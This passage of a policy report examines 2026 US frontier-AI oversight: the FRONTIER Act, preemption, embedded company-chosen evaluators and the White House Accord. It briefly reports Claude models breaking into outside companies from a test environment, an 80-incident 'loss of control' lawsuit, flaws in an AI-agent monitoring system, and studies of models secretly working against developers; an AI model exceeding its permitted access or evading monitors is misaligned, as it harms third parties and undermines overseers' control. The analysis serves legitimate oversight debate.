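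The longer-term loss could be greater. If the government never licensed an IVO, or if the licensed ones proved too lenient, no state could require its own audit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who objects even to a three-year ban, as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replies that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most and can lead some services to leave a state. His argument is weaker here because the state laws in question apply to large developers.

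### The constitutional limit on private power

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Private bodies may therefore advise and assist, as long as a public authority makes the final decision.

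The FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe under this test because IVOs would assess and recommend, while the Secretary would issue emergency orders and courts would impose penalties. Unlike the coal producers, who competed with one another, IVOs don't compete with the developers they assess. A rule that made an IVO's recommendations binding, with no appeal to an official, would be more vulnerable.

However, the limit does little to stop evaluators from replacing oversight. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company helps calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. A lower court had complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures, but the Supreme Court found it enough that the commission kept control. An understaffed Under Secretary who accepted every IVO report would probably satisfy the Constitution as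 well.

*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill does not link its limits on state law to its federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the limits could remain, and then neither the federal government nor the states could require an audit.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Neither committee appears to have held a vote.

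The November elections changed the Act's prospects, since Democrats will control both chambers from January and bills that haven't passed by 3 January will lapse. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Illinois could then keep its audit if it was stricter, and California could go ahead with compulsory testing. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

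Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has a rival bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system to slow down or shut down. The FRONTIER Act would reserve that power for the Commerce Department in imminent catastrophes, so the two bills conflict as written. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. Trahan had not released the full text of the new FRONTIER Act by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

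## Company-chosen auditors and the White House Accord

In September 2026, while Congress and the states were still arguing over who should evaluate frontier models, the largest American developers began choosing their own evaluators. Government rules could later come to rely on these evaluators, as they did on bond raters. Moody's had been rating bonds for 27 years when the Comptroller of the Currency's 1936 rule directed banks to consult rating manuals.

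### The promise of employee-like access

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices and use its internal systems, whereas most outside testers see only the model. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, assess whether its models behaved as intended and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access.

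Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace these payments.

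Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Anthropic's model, Claude. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on evaluators' independence. One of its minimum conditions was that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture seems to fail that condition. A damaging report on Claude could hurt a product that Accenture's consultants recommend to clients, even if Accenture received a fixed fee regardless of its findings.

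METR, the non-profit evaluator, takes no money from AI companies or their executives and planned to fund its own work at Anthropic. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### Who may publish what

The promise about publication was soon in doubt. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas discussed included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it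 wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

Companies reasonably fear leaks, but the details they most want to protect, such as how they trained a model, can show whether the model is dangerous. A contract seen by Reuters already let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may publicly criticise without revealing the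 redacted material. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. METR is also there at Anthropic's invitation, and no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

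OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi describes the agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit on publication |
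|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions, and a special rule for what employees say |
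| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published lessons |

Apollo's six-person team will stay four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first task on Amodei's list.

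The special rule for Apollo concerns information from employees. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was down for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only after establishing the fact independently or receiving formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm such information, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also keep out true accounts that embarrass OpenAI.

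Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved, and no assessor can read employees' internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

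Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Whoever is right, the firings give other employees a reason to be careful.

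### How much time and freedom evaluators have had

A 2025 review by METR shows these terms in use. OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to have dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, although the scope was "intentionally narrow", as METR (2025) disclosed, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval.

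After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI. The company first gave them two days on site, and the investigation eventually took six days over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

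OpenAI redacted parts of the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their drafting and redactions were also influenced by a worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident. This is a conflict of interest even though no money changed hands. An evaluator that depends on invitations has to think about the next one, even if it cares only about safety, because it can do no good without access.

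The same two organisations also tried out embedded evaluation of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI escorted on site and supplied with devices that stayed on the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the organisations gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

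Invited evaluators can still reach unwelcome conclusions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR saw non-public material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A rating agency's clients would not have paid for such a finding. METR does not depend on fees, which probably helps explain why it published one, and Anthropic let the criticism stand in public. But the finding had no legal consequence, and nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding what should follow from it.

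### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have an independent board committee receive all the resulting reports.

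The White House added dates on 3 December, after a meeting for which SpaceX was listed in place of xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. These standards are the companies' own and do not cover who is fit to be an auditor, how long an audit should take or what the auditor must see.

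The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that misses these dates faces no penalty under it. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, no government body supervises the Accord or certifies compliance. A company that falsely told customers or investors that it had complied might be liable under ordinary laws against deception. Public authorities also keep their existing powers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

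The Accord does not approve any auditor or give an auditor's findings legal effect, and the findings go to the company's own board. In its present form it therefore involves neither recognition nor regulatory reliance. It also leaves the testing method open, so a company could satisfy it with a short review by a firm of its choice. OpenAI has presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. Apollo and METR will look at whether OpenAI would detect misbehaving models, but no assessor has the job of checking all the controls that the Accord covers.

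The Accord could still produce reliance indirectly. American courts treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive evidence. If all six signatories hire outside auditors, a developer that hires none may have to explain why after an accident, and insurers and large customers may start asking for audit reports. The audits that companies arrange for themselves in 2027 may also set the "best practices" that Illinois's auditors must follow from 2028.

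The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies may therefore be cautious about agreeing on common terms for evaluators.

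### What developers want in law

Developers have also told lawmakers what kind of outside evaluation to require, and Anthropic has been the most specific. In 2024 it wanted a testing regime to develop gradually through trial and error. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party for models above a threshold of computing power, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay. The framework would require each covered developer to engage, within six months of the law, at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models. Its published review would also cover whether any redactions were justified,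 but could not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

Anthropic's October agreement with METR closely resembles this proposal. It puts architecture off limits, keeps redactions narrow, and lets METR criticise them. A legislator who wants tested wording for an evaluation law will therefore find an agreement already in operation, designed by one of the regulated companies. By October Anthropic was also pitching its own bill to lawmakers, according to a Politico report cited by Kalkar and colleagues.

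Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. That charge is too simple, because a company trying to capture its regulator would not normally ask for one that could stop its main work. But a costly compulsory regime could suit a large developer better than a small one, and Anthropic would enter it with an evaluator already in its offices.

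OpenAI's May 2026 guide, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, recommends ways to design evaluations and is meant to "help inform emerging standards". Developers already impose some standards on evaluators directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the isolation rules the company set for its partners' cybersecurity tests after Claude models broke into outside companies from a test environment that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. The rules have an obvious safety purpose, but they also show how easily the company under evaluation can end up writing the evaluator's procedures.

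### Whether early choices will last

Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that if evaluation on those companies' terms became normal, it would serve a narrow purpose centred on developers. They warn that choices made now will determine which risks evaluators examine, which companies they cover and whom they serve. Co-author Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Chowdhury and the others work for organisations that evaluate AI or want to but were not chosen by the developers, so they have an interest too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whose company is not a signatory, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

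The history of credit ratings supports part of this warning, since the SEC staff's test of market acceptance favoured firms already in the market. California's agency will soon have to judge which applicants for IVO status have enough expertise, and an applicant that has spent months inside Anthropic or OpenAI can show its expertise much more easily than one that no developer has admitted. The agency could correct for this by accepting other evidence of skill, such as results on a test it sets itself.

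A law can change the terms of access more easily than the list of evaluators. Legislators can write a rule such as Illinois's on unredacted materials without any evaluator's help, but they cannot create experienced evaluators by statute.

The best argument for the present arrangements is that embedded evaluation moves some expertise in frontier AI safety out of the developers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that most of this expertise sits inside the developers and should in time exist outside them. (Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and Hadfield co-wrote the regulatory market proposal.) The sums are also large for the field. $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, more than twice the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators have also won better terms with experience. In 2025 METR needed OpenAI's approval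 to publish a post about a narrow review, and a year later Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings.

But Freedman and Hadfield use the point to argue for a law, because they think a system that relies on voluntary disclosure is not a safety system. The expertise also spreads less than it could. METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, so even METR colleagues on other projects with the company cannot see what it learns. If developers barred evaluators from working at two companies at once, few people could compare developers' practices, a skill that a licensing authority would badly need.

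The practice will probably mean there are more and better evaluators to license under a later law. It does little for the officials who would license them, since no government employee works alongside these teams or receives their unredacted reports. It would help if developers admitted a few public staff on the same terms as METR, or if governments seconded officials to the evaluators. California is already considering whether to put IVOs inside the laboratories. If it did so without sending any of its own staff, it would still rely on the evaluators' own account of how well they had done the job.
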